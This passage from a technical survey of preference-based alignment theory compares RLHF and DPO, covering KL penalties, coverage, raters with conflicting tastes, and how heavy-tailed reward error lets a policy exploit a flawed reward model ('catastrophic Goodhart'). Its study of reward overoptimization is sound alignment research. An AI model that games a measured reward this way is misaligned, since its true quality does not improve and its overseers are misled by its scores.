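Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 and β = 0.03 for summarization. If rewards spanned a range of 1, e^(1/β) would be about 22,000 and 3 × 10¹⁴, respectively. Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling performed about as well as more careful methods in simulations, but they set β = 1, where the theory predicts little difference. The theorem helps explain why an unmodified reward model can work well when the penalty is strong, but its guarantee is too loose to explain anything when the penalty is weak.

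### Picking only the top-ranked response

If a reward model will only be used to choose the best of several answers, there is no need to recover every probability in π*. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* proposes a criterion for this case called temperature-zero regret, which is the true reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks first. Under certain assumptions, this loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of ε takes only about log(1/ε) comparisons.

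In the running example, a learner can be almost certain which response is better long before it can estimate precisely how often π* would give each one. B beats A in 73% of comparisons, so the chance that B fails to win a majority of m comparisons is at most 0.887^m, which is 0.25% for 50 comparisons and about 0.0006% for 100. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap between the two rewards still has a standard error of about 0.23, when the true gap is 1.

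The theorem requires that, under every reward function the learner considers, the best response beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. If the margin could be arbitrarily small, no number of comparisons would be enough to identify the best response in every case, and the worst-case loss would return to about 1/√n. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the functions considered and that the set of these functions is compact, which roughly means that a finite number of them can approximate all the rest.

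The margin is a strong assumption because it must hold for every candidate reward function. The paper's own simulation violates it. The true reward's best response, out of six, always led by at least 0.27, but the candidates included a function that scores every response the same. The loss still fell quickly. Over logs of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, while a 1/n curve explained 65.6%.

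Rare responses are a further problem. In a log of 100 pairs from the reference policy, only about two comparisons involve C, so as the log grows, the chance that C comes out on top falls far more slowly than the chance that A does. It still falls exponentially, but at a rate proportional to how often C appears. For a response the reference policy gives once in a million times, an exponential guarantee may be of little use at any realistic sample size.

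In the offline setting, this criterion barely depends on the KL penalty, because β changes neither the reward model nor its top-ranked response. The fast rate for this criterion comes from the margin between responses, while the 1/n rate comes from the curvature that the penalty adds to the objective.

### Reconciling the two measures

Huang and colleagues prove that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, while the results above show that it makes learning faster. These findings are compatible because they use different losses. Huang and colleagues compare policies by true reward alone, with no credit for staying close to the reference policy. The fast rates are for approximating π*, which may itself have a much lower true reward than the best policy.

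A strong penalty makes this difference obvious.

| β | Penalized loss of the reference policy | True reward of π* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 2.00 |

At β = 10, a developer who kept the reference policy and collected no data would have a penalized loss of only 0.013, but the policy's true reward would be 1.38, well below the 2 from always answering B. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives the same warning for problems with several steps. Its bound has an exponential factor that grows with the number of steps, H. Raising β in proportion to H² controls that factor, but also changes the objective and can make the problem trivial.

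If developers value the reference policy for its variety and for qualities the reward model does not score, the penalty reflects part of what they want, so the penalized objective is a reasonable measure of success. If they added the penalty only to guard against errors in the reward model, true reward is the more useful measure.

A guarantee on the penalized objective can be converted into one on true reward. Let π_c be any comparison policy. Since π* has the highest penalized value,

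J(π_c) − β KL(π_c‖π_ref) ≤ J_β(π*)

The trained policy's true reward J(π̂) is at least its penalized value J_β(π̂), because the penalty is never negative. Combining the two gives

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ [J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂)] + β KL(π_c‖π_ref)

The last term is the cost of having aimed at the penalized objective. With the fast rate, the bound becomes SAC/(βn) + β KL(π_c‖π_ref). A large β keeps the first term small but increases the second. The two are equal at β = √(SAC / (n × KL(π_c‖π_ref))), where their sum is

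2 × √(SAC × KL(π_c‖π_ref) / n)

so the 1/√n rate returns. If this β is below √(SAC/n), the slow rate applies instead, but the sum still falls only as 1/√n. The table below uses SAC = 1,000 and a comparison policy with a divergence of 0.94 nats, the same as always answering B.

| β | Bound with 100,000 ratings | Bound with 10,000,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.095 |
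| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.019 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

At β = 1, extra data hardly improve the bound, because almost all of the bound comes from the penalty. The lowest value in each column falls about tenfold with a hundred times as much data. This agrees with the established results on true reward, which Zhao, Ji and colleagues describe in the conference poster for the KL-PCB paper as all being of order 1/ε².

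C describes the coverage of π*, which changes with β, so SAC cannot be held fixed as β varies. In the problem that Huang and colleagues used against DPO, for example, the reference policy answers Safe half the time and gives the better response, Good, with probability 1/(2n). As β falls to 1/(2 ln n), π* moves much of its probability to Good, C rises to about n, and the fast-rate bound no longer guarantees anything. If β stays above that level, comparing against a policy that always answers Safe adds at least ln 2/(2 ln n) to the bound, or 0.05 for n = 1,000. The converted guarantee therefore improves only as 1/log n, the same slow rate that Huang and colleagues prove for DPO.

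KL-PCB does better on this problem than the converted bound suggests. If Good and Bad are missing from the data, it gives both a score of −1, so with a small β it answers Safe almost every time. The slower kind of guarantee that Xiong and colleagues proved explains this, because it applies to any comparison policy that the data cover, not only π*.

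## Reward model plus reinforcement learning compared with direct preference optimization

DPO starts from the same penalized objective as standard RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the policy. Early papers therefore often described it as a way to get the same policy with less compute. This is true under certain assumptions, but fixed datasets and real networks violate some of them.

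### Deriving the DPO loss

For any reward function r, the best policy under the penalty is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels in the Bradley–Terry model:

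P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and fit it by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

This is the usual reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref), the policy's implied reward, in place of r̂.

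In the running example at β = 1, the implied rewards under π* are −0.51 for A and 0.49 for B. Each is lower than the true reward by β log Z, or 1.51. The implied rewards still differ by 1, so they give the correct probability, 73%, that B wins a comparison with A.

Writing rewards this way loses no generality if the policy can be any distribution, because we can choose the undetermined constant for each prompt so that Z(x) equals 1.

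Each DPO training step raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by σ(implied reward of loser − implied reward of winner). At the start, all implied rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, the weight is 0.12 for a pair the policy orders correctly with an implied reward gap of 2, and 0.88 for a pair it orders incorrectly by the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

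### When the two methods return the same policy

RLHF and DPO both reach π* under these premises:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The data determine the reward gap between any two responses to a prompt.
- The reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent π*.
- Both methods use the same β and reference policy, and both find the exact optimum.

The two methods can also produce the same suboptimal policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data the methods do equally well whenever the candidate reward functions are exactly the implied rewards of the candidate policies, even if the true reward and the optimal policy are not among the candidates. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same functions, and the best policy for an implied reward is the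 policy that implied it.

The second premise is the hardest to meet with a fixed dataset. Song and colleagues point out that the claimed equivalence requires the implied rewards to be accurate for every response. But supervised learning can guarantee at best a small average error on responses like those in the data.

### A response that the data never contain

Song and colleagues show how much the difference between those two kinds of accuracy can matter. Their construction has three responses, the third of which the reference policy never gives. For example, suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.40 and C zero, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy then gives A a probability of 0.356 and B 0.644, and its penalized value is 1.52.

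If the implied rewards of A and B are each lowered by 0.1, their probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−0.1), to 0.322 and 0.583, and the remaining 0.095 goes to C. The implied reward gap between A and B has not changed, so this policy fits every comparison as well as π* does. Its implied rewards, computed with the correct constant, have a mean squared error of only 0.01 against the true rewards on the reference policy's responses. But the policy sometimes gives C, which the reference policy never gives, so its KL divergence is infinite and its penalized value is minus infinity.

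RLHF avoids this result because its penalty applies to fresh samples from the trained policy. Nearly one in ten samples from the policy above would be C, and each would incur a penalty. DPO calculates log ratios only for stored responses, which never include C.

A real language model gives every text some probability, because its softmax never outputs exactly zero. The divergence is therefore finite rather than infinite, and its size depends on how rare C is.

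| Reference probability of C | KL of the faulty policy (nats) | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 4.2 | −2.7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21.7 | −20.2 |
| 0 | infinite | minus infinity |

The loss grows only logarithmically as C becomes rarer, so "minus infinity" overstates the practical danger. But if C has probability 10⁻²⁰, no dataset will contain it, and the comparisons cannot distinguish the faulty policy from the best one. The faulty policy is also worse than making no change.

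Song and colleagues also give an example with no zero probabilities. If the reference policy gives some response with probability 1/n⁴ and its implied reward is too high by n, the mean squared error is only 1/n², but the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), is at least about n/β − 4 ln n. For n = 100 and β = 1, the error is 0.0001 and the divergence is at least about 82 nats.

These constructions show that a good fit does not rule out a bad policy, but they do not show that training would produce one. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) note in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO can output such a policy. A simulation by Song and colleagues suggests that the drift can happen. They trained DPO on comparisons among half of 500 unrelated responses, and the average probability of the other half rose.

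A rise in the probability of unseen responses can also be desirable. In another simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the comparisons covered 50 of the responses but not the best one. Both RLHF and DPO learned the value of the features and correctly raised the probability of the best response, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. Moving probability to unseen responses is harmful only when the data provide no information about their quality.

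### Coverage within a KL ball

Song and colleagues describe the difference between the methods in terms of coverage. All-policy coverage bounds the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for every policy π. Their weaker condition, coverage within a KL ball, bounds it only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most a fixed radius.

This condition is enough for RLHF because its policy always lies in such a ball. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. By the exponential formula, the divergence of the RLHF policy π̂ is

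KL(π̂‖π_ref) = E_π̂[r̂]/β − log Z

Jensen's inequality gives log Z ≥ E_ref[r̂]/β, so the divergence is at most 1/β times the difference between the average scores under π̂ and the reference policy, which is at most 2R/β. Let C_ball be the largest ratio that any policy within this radius reaches, and let ε be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. The penalized loss is then at most of order C_ball × √ε. The proof compares the reward errors under π* and π̂, then uses the ratios to convert them into errors on the reference policy's responses.

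For DPO, the same argument requires the constant for all policies, because nothing confines DPO's policy to the ball. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give C an unlimited score. They consider a limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, whereas DPO's implied rewards have no natural limit.

The advantage can be small. In the running example, we can shift the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. At β = 1 the KL ball has a radius of 2 nats, and policies inside it give C at most 58% of the time, so C_ball is 58 instead of 100. When β is below about 0.43, the ball contains every policy and the two conditions are the same.

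For text, C_ball is finite but can be almost as large as the constant for all policies. Take a 24-token continuation with a reference probability of 10⁻¹¹². A KL ball of 20 nats excludes the policy that always gives this continuation, but includes one that gives it 8% of the time, which is about 10¹¹¹ times the reference probability. A policy that exactly solves the RLHF problem has much smaller ratios, because the exponential formula limits them to e^(2R/β), or about 5 × 10⁸ for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Bounded scores and accurate optimization therefore give more useful protection than a limit on the divergence alone.

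### Adding a fresh-sample penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues propose a compromise, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It minimizes

DPO loss + λ × KL(π‖π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored comparisons. It then samples responses from the current policy and uses their log ratios to estimate the divergence. These samples need no labels or reward model. With a strict limit of 2R/β on the divergence, the method would have the same guarantee as RLHF, but developers do not know the right limit in practice, so they tune λ instead.

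The main test used Pythia models trained on the TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the win rates.

| Model size | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

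The divergence fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. The gain in win rate is clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is less than twice the variation between runs. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO and to 8.09 with HyPO.

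HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than PPO had in published results. If the missing penalty on fresh samples were DPO's only disadvantage, HyPO should have matched PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

### Choosing the loss, the base policy and the data

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyze a family of offline methods. Each method applies a loss to the difference in log(π/μ) between two responses, where μ is a base policy. DPO uses the logistic loss with μ = π_ref, and IPO uses a squared loss with the same base.

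They define a target policy, which minimizes the expected loss, and measure error by KL(target‖π). Up to constants, the error is at most

√(Cε/c) + e^M × Cε/c

Here ε is how far the trained policy's loss is above the minimum, and c is the curvature of the loss around that minimum. C is how much larger squared errors can be on the target's responses than on the data's, and M limits the size of the differences in implied reward.

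The choice of loss matters because it changes c. The curvature of the logistic loss is 0.25 when the two implied rewards are equal, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Where the loss is nearly flat, it provides little information about how large the gap should be. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

The base policy determines the target. With μ = π_ref and Bradley–Terry preferences, the DPO target is π*. Some methods drop the reference policy and use a uniform base, so their target depends only on rewards. In the running example at β = 1, this target gives C a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.002, because it does not penalize responses that are rare under π_ref.

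The bound depends on the data through C, which concerns only the target policy's responses. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs coverage of all policies, because the two results measure error in opposite directions. Since π* never gives response C, the faulty policy π that gives it 9.5% of the time has an infinite KL(π‖π*), but KL(π*‖π) is only 0.1 nats. The bound also assumes that M is finite, and DPO does nothing to keep M small.

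The experiment trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR and used a Gemini model as the judge. With the logistic loss, summaries were best after about 2,000 training steps and then became much worse. With the squared loss, they improved about as quickly and stayed good over 20,000 steps. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses collapsed under the logistic loss but fell only mildly under the squared loss. With the squared loss, using π_ref as the base was consistently better than using a uniform base. With the logistic loss, the comparison was unclear because both versions had already collapsed by the time the difference between them became large.

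### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

DPO can fail even with unlimited data and good coverage if the network cannot represent π*. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then returns the policy whose implied rewards best predict people's choices, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected.

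Their example uses the same rewards as the running example, up to a constant, but the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C. Raising A's probability relative to C's therefore always lowers B's probability.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. A's reward is 1 higher than C's, so DPO sets βθ = 1 to match that gap. This makes B, the best response, less likely than before. RLHF learns all three rewards from the same data and then searches for the θ with the highest penalized value. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

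| Method and data | Probability of B | True reward | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all A against C | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, every pair equally often | 0.48 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, almost all A against B | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| RLHF | 0.66 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

No policy here can give any response more than three times its reference probability, so all-policy coverage holds. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage is not sufficient for DPO. Song and colleagues prove that it is sufficient, but they also assume that the implied rewards are accurate, which is impossible for this policy. The worst result also requires very uneven data. Pairs drawn independently from this reference policy would include each combination equally often, and DPO would then improve on the reference policy, though less than RLHF would.

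The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. A constraint limits them to changes that would not affect the RLHF solution, at least for policies near the reference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AuxDPO on a general preference dataset answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The same model scored 27.1% when trained with DPO and 25.4% before training. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so the experiment does not show whether it matches RLHF on real text.

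### When a separate reward model helps

Shi and colleagues work out which method does better on the penalized objective with unlimited data and exact optimization.

| | Reward model can represent r* | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent π*** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either may be better |

New labels do not necessarily help DPO when the policy model is the more limited one. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO's gap to RLHF stays the same even when comparisons are collected on the current policy's responses with a sampling scheme designed for DPO. But when the reward and policy models are limited in the same way, DPO with new labels can outperform RLHF with a fixed reward model.

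A policy is generally harder to learn than a reward model. The reward model only has to score finished text, while the policy has to learn the token weights in π*. These weights combine the reward with the reference policy's behavior, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. This helps explain how InstructGPT could use a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

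Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and weakened the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with a perfect reward and a weak policy, while online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. When both were weakened, RLHF did worse, probably because its reward model was especially limited.

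Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compare the two methods on limited data in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assume that the reward is linear in d_R features and the policy's log probabilities are linear in d_P features. Apart from the reward lost to the KL penalty itself, the loss in true reward from n comparisons is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. A very small β therefore works poorly for DPO. The best value is about √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's loss of order √(d_P/n). With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, these rates are about 0.03 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

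If the true reward is not linear, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO's corresponding error shrinks as β decreases, provided the dataset is large enough to support a small β.

Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the two models have the same number of features, d. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward of the first depends on only k of the features. With n comparisons, a reward learner that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d². For d = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constant factors, these errors are 69/n and 1,000/n, so DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

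This advantage depends on a reward estimator that searches over small sets of features, which is usually impractical. For a practical estimator, the proved error is of order √(k log(d)/n). At a million comparisons, where the lower bound for DPO begins to apply, this error is 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The theorem therefore proves the advantage only for the impractical estimator. Experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons give some evidence of an advantage in practice, since a separately trained reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied rewards as the data became scarcer.

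## What the guarantees assume and what they cannot promise

The guarantees for learning from fixed preference data assume that the set of candidate reward functions is small and includes the true one, that a single Bradley–Terry reward describes every rater, that rewards are bounded, that prompts in use come from the same source as those in the data, and that training finds the exact optimum. Violating some of these assumptions adds a fixed error to a bound, while violating others leaves no bound.

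### The set of candidate rewards

If the true reward is not among the candidates, more comparisons only bring the estimate closer to the best candidate. That candidate's error remains no matter how large the dataset is, and poor coverage can magnify it for a policy that often gives rare responses, such as C in the running example.

Pessimism can also fail when the reward model is misspecified. As data accumulate, the confidence set shrinks around the wrong candidate and eventually excludes the true reward, so the pessimistic estimates may be too high. Widening the set can allow for the misspecification, but this requires knowing roughly how large it is.

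A larger set of candidate policies makes a misfit less likely but weakens the bounds. The bound in the χPO theorem contains the factor √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of comparisons. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, so log|Π| can be about 11 billion. Huang and colleagues trained a network of about that size on 93,000 comparisons. The factor is then about 350, which makes the bound on the loss hundreds of times the range of rewards. If training changed only a million parameters, the factor would still be about 11.

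The usual fix is to count only enough candidates to approximate all the others, or to use the number of features, d, instead. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* relies on such an approximation, but it proves only that the constant in its exponential rate is positive and does not give a value. Such results show how the error shrinks as n grows, but a developer cannot use them to calculate how many comparisons a particular network needs.

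### Two groups of raters with opposite tastes

Suppose three quarters of raters score A at 1 and B at 2, as in the running example. The remaining quarter also score A at 1, but they strongly dislike B and score it at −4. C is rare enough to leave out. A's average reward is 1 and B's is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5, so A is better on average by 0.5.

Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the pooled comparisons are misleading. B beats A with probability

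0.75 × σ(1) + 0.25 × σ(−5) = 0.55

With unlimited data, the reward model therefore scores B higher than A by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. At β = 0.1, the trained policy answers B 83% of the time, and the average reward falls from 0.80 under the reference policy to 0.59. The best policy for the average reward would answer B 0.4% of the time.

The minority's strong dislike has little effect because a comparison records only which response won, and a gap of 50 would produce almost the same choices as a gap of 5.

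No other method can fix this using the same data, because the comparisons would look identical if every rater preferred B by 0.20, and then B would be the right answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that no method can learn how responses rank by average reward without information about who gave each label. The paper uses the average because other rules, such as maximizing the reward of the worst-off group, depend on constants that comparisons cannot determine.

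With three or more responses, the result also depends on which pairs people compared. When Bradley–Terry raters with different rewards are pooled, generally no single reward fits their combined preferences, and DPO ranks responses by how often they win against the others in the dataset. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 20% of the questions, the ranking by win rate changed with the mix of alternatives.

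In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost by pooling comparisons from different raters. They assume that each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses as if the rewards were k times those utilities. If each rater makes one comparison, then for every method there is some population where it achieves only about 2/k of the best average utility, or one fifth at k = 10.

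RLHF with a KL limit can do exponentially worse. In one construction, nearly all raters assign a utility of 1 to a popular response, 1/k to a plain response and 0 to a niche response, while a tiny minority likes only the niche response. Almost all comparisons are against the popular response. If k = 10 and the minority is one rater in 4,000, the niche response beats the popular one in 0.030% of their comparisons, and the plain response beats it in 0.025%. The reward model therefore ranks the niche response above the plain one.

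If the reference policy almost never gives the popular response and splits its answers evenly between the other two, a KL limit of ln 2 lets RLHF move nearly all the probability to the niche response. The niche response has an average utility of 0.00025, compared with 0.1 for the plain response. This failure requires comparisons that mostly involve a response the reference policy rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether anything as bad can happen when the pairs come from the reference policy.

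Nash learning, which treats preference as a two-player game, achieves the best possible factor under any KL limit. But that result assumes labelers compare every pair of responses often enough, which is hard to arrange with a fixed dataset.

Information about the raters allows other repairs. If the dataset records which labels came from the same person, a learner can estimate how much raters differ and use that estimate to partly correct DPO. If raters of every type judge each pair, the learner can keep only the labels on which they all agree. In the example with A and B, we can treat the raters as four equally common types, three who like B and one who dislikes it. The odds that all four pick B rather than all picking A are e^(3 − 5), and dividing the exponent by 4 gives −0.5, the correct average gap.

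However, the four raters would agree on only 2.2% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any DPO-style loss that finds the right policy must discard all the pairs on which raters disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding these pairs, but the developer must know each rater's type.

In a test of the unanimous-label method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three simulated types of rater preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy's implied rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The simulation redrew the labels until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the discarded labels.

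### Bounded rewards, familiar prompts and exact training

Many of the bounds grow exponentially with the range of rewards and become infinite if the range is unbounded. Developers can clip extreme scores, which restores the guarantee for the clipped reward but changes what the policy learns to do. For example, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

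The guarantees bound the average loss over the prompts in the data. Let W be the largest ratio between how often a prompt appears in use and how often it appears in the data. The penalized loss on a prompt is never negative, so the average loss in use is at most W times the average in the data. If medical questions make up 0.1% of the data but 10% of use, with the same mix of medical questions in both, W is at least 100, so the bound is at least 100 times weaker.

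If the developer knows the new mix, giving the medical comparisons more weight can help, although there are few of them. W is infinite for kinds of prompts that never appear in the data. A reward with known features can still carry over to those prompts, because feature weights learned on some prompts apply to all, but only if raters value the same features on the new prompts.

Inexact optimization harms the pessimistic methods less. If training stops with a pessimistic score δ below the best possible, the middle of the three differences in the proof for pessimistic maximum likelihood is at most δ instead of zero, so the bound on the loss grows by δ. However, δ is unknown in practice because nobody can compute the best possible score for a large language model. For DPO and χPO, stopping early leaves errors in the implied rewards, and poor coverage can magnify those errors.

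### What a limit on the KL rules out

Suppose none of these premises holds, but we know that the trained policy has a small KL divergence from the reference policy. This alone limits how often the trained policy can do something rare. Let q be the reference probability of some event, such as giving dangerous instructions, and let p be its probability under the trained policy. Grouping responses by whether the event happens cannot increase the divergence, so

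KL ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≥ p ln(1/q) − ln 2

The second step holds because the entropy of a two-way choice is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

For a divergence of 10 nats and an event with a reference probability of one in a billion, the limit is 10.69/20.72, or about 52%. This limit is nearly exact, because a policy that produces the event 52% of the time and otherwise follows the reference has a divergence of about 10 nats. The next table gives the highest possible probability of the event, calculated from the first inequality.

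| Reference probability | KL of 0.1 nats | KL of 1 nat | KL of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.2% | 1.6% | 15% |

Shifting the token probabilities from 50–50 to 60–40 throughout a 500-token response is enough to reach a KL limit of 10 nats. The limit applies only to the total, so the policy could instead put all 10 nats of divergence into the first few tokens and then continue as the reference would after that opening. A limit of 0.1 nats per token on a 1,000-token response allows 100 nats in total, enough to make an event with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴³ certain.

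Averaging the divergence over prompts weakens the limit further. A policy with an average divergence of 0.1 nats can diverge from the reference by 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the rest.

Bounded rewards give stronger protection if training finds the exact optimum. If rewards span a range of 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy would then have at most about a 2-in-100,000 chance.

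### Heavy-tailed reward error

Kwa and colleagues show what can happen when the reward is unbounded, writing the measured reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. They prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that target on average while staying within the limit.

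The proof constructs such a policy by taking all responses that score above a high threshold t, raising their total probability to 10/t, and scaling down the rest. This raises the average measured reward by at least about 10 for any high threshold, but the KL depends on how rare those high scores were under the reference policy. The table compares two cases, where the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³ or e^(−t).

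| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL for 1/t³ (nats) | C^π for 1/t³ | KL for e^(−t) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10.0 |

The KL divergence needed for the same gain falls toward zero as the threshold rises if the tail is heavy (1/t³), but stays at about 10 nats if the tail is light (e^(−t)).

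If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy gains nothing in true quality. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when true quality is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero divergence from the reference has almost the same average true quality as the reference. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. No value of β prevents it, because the penalized objective has no maximum and the sum Z in the exponential formula is infinite.

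The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the measured reward and the divergence without limit, which might also improve true quality. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, objected that scores extreme enough to change the policy would be easy to spot during training. The respondent agreed for current methods but said that developers might be unable to inspect training under future methods.

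The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Suppose true quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with standard deviation 3. With a KL of 10 nats, the exponential formula raises the measured reward by 14.1, of which 1.4 is true quality. Without the error, the same KL would raise true quality by 4.5. The error removes about two thirds of the possible gain, but true quality still improves and keeps improving as β falls.

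Independence between error and true quality is essential here. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where errors occur only in mediocre responses, meaning those within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors average zero but have twice the spread of true quality. If we select responses with very high scores, most are overrated mediocre ones, because large errors are more common than exceptional quality. True quality stops rising no matter how high we set the score threshold.

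To find out which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, while the Llama model's texts averaged 0.33. Using that sequence 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

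These reward models show little sign of heavy-tailed error, although a stronger search might find worse cases. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization even with light-tailed error, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on true quality.

### Stronger penalties for extreme rewards

In the heavy-tails table, C^π rises as the KL falls, so a limit on C^π rules out this construction at high thresholds. If the measured reward has a finite variance V under the reference policy, no policy can raise the average measured reward by more than √(V × (C^π − 1)) over the reference policy's average.

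Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of penalties called Rényi divergences. The divergence of order α is

D_α = log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α] / (α − 1)

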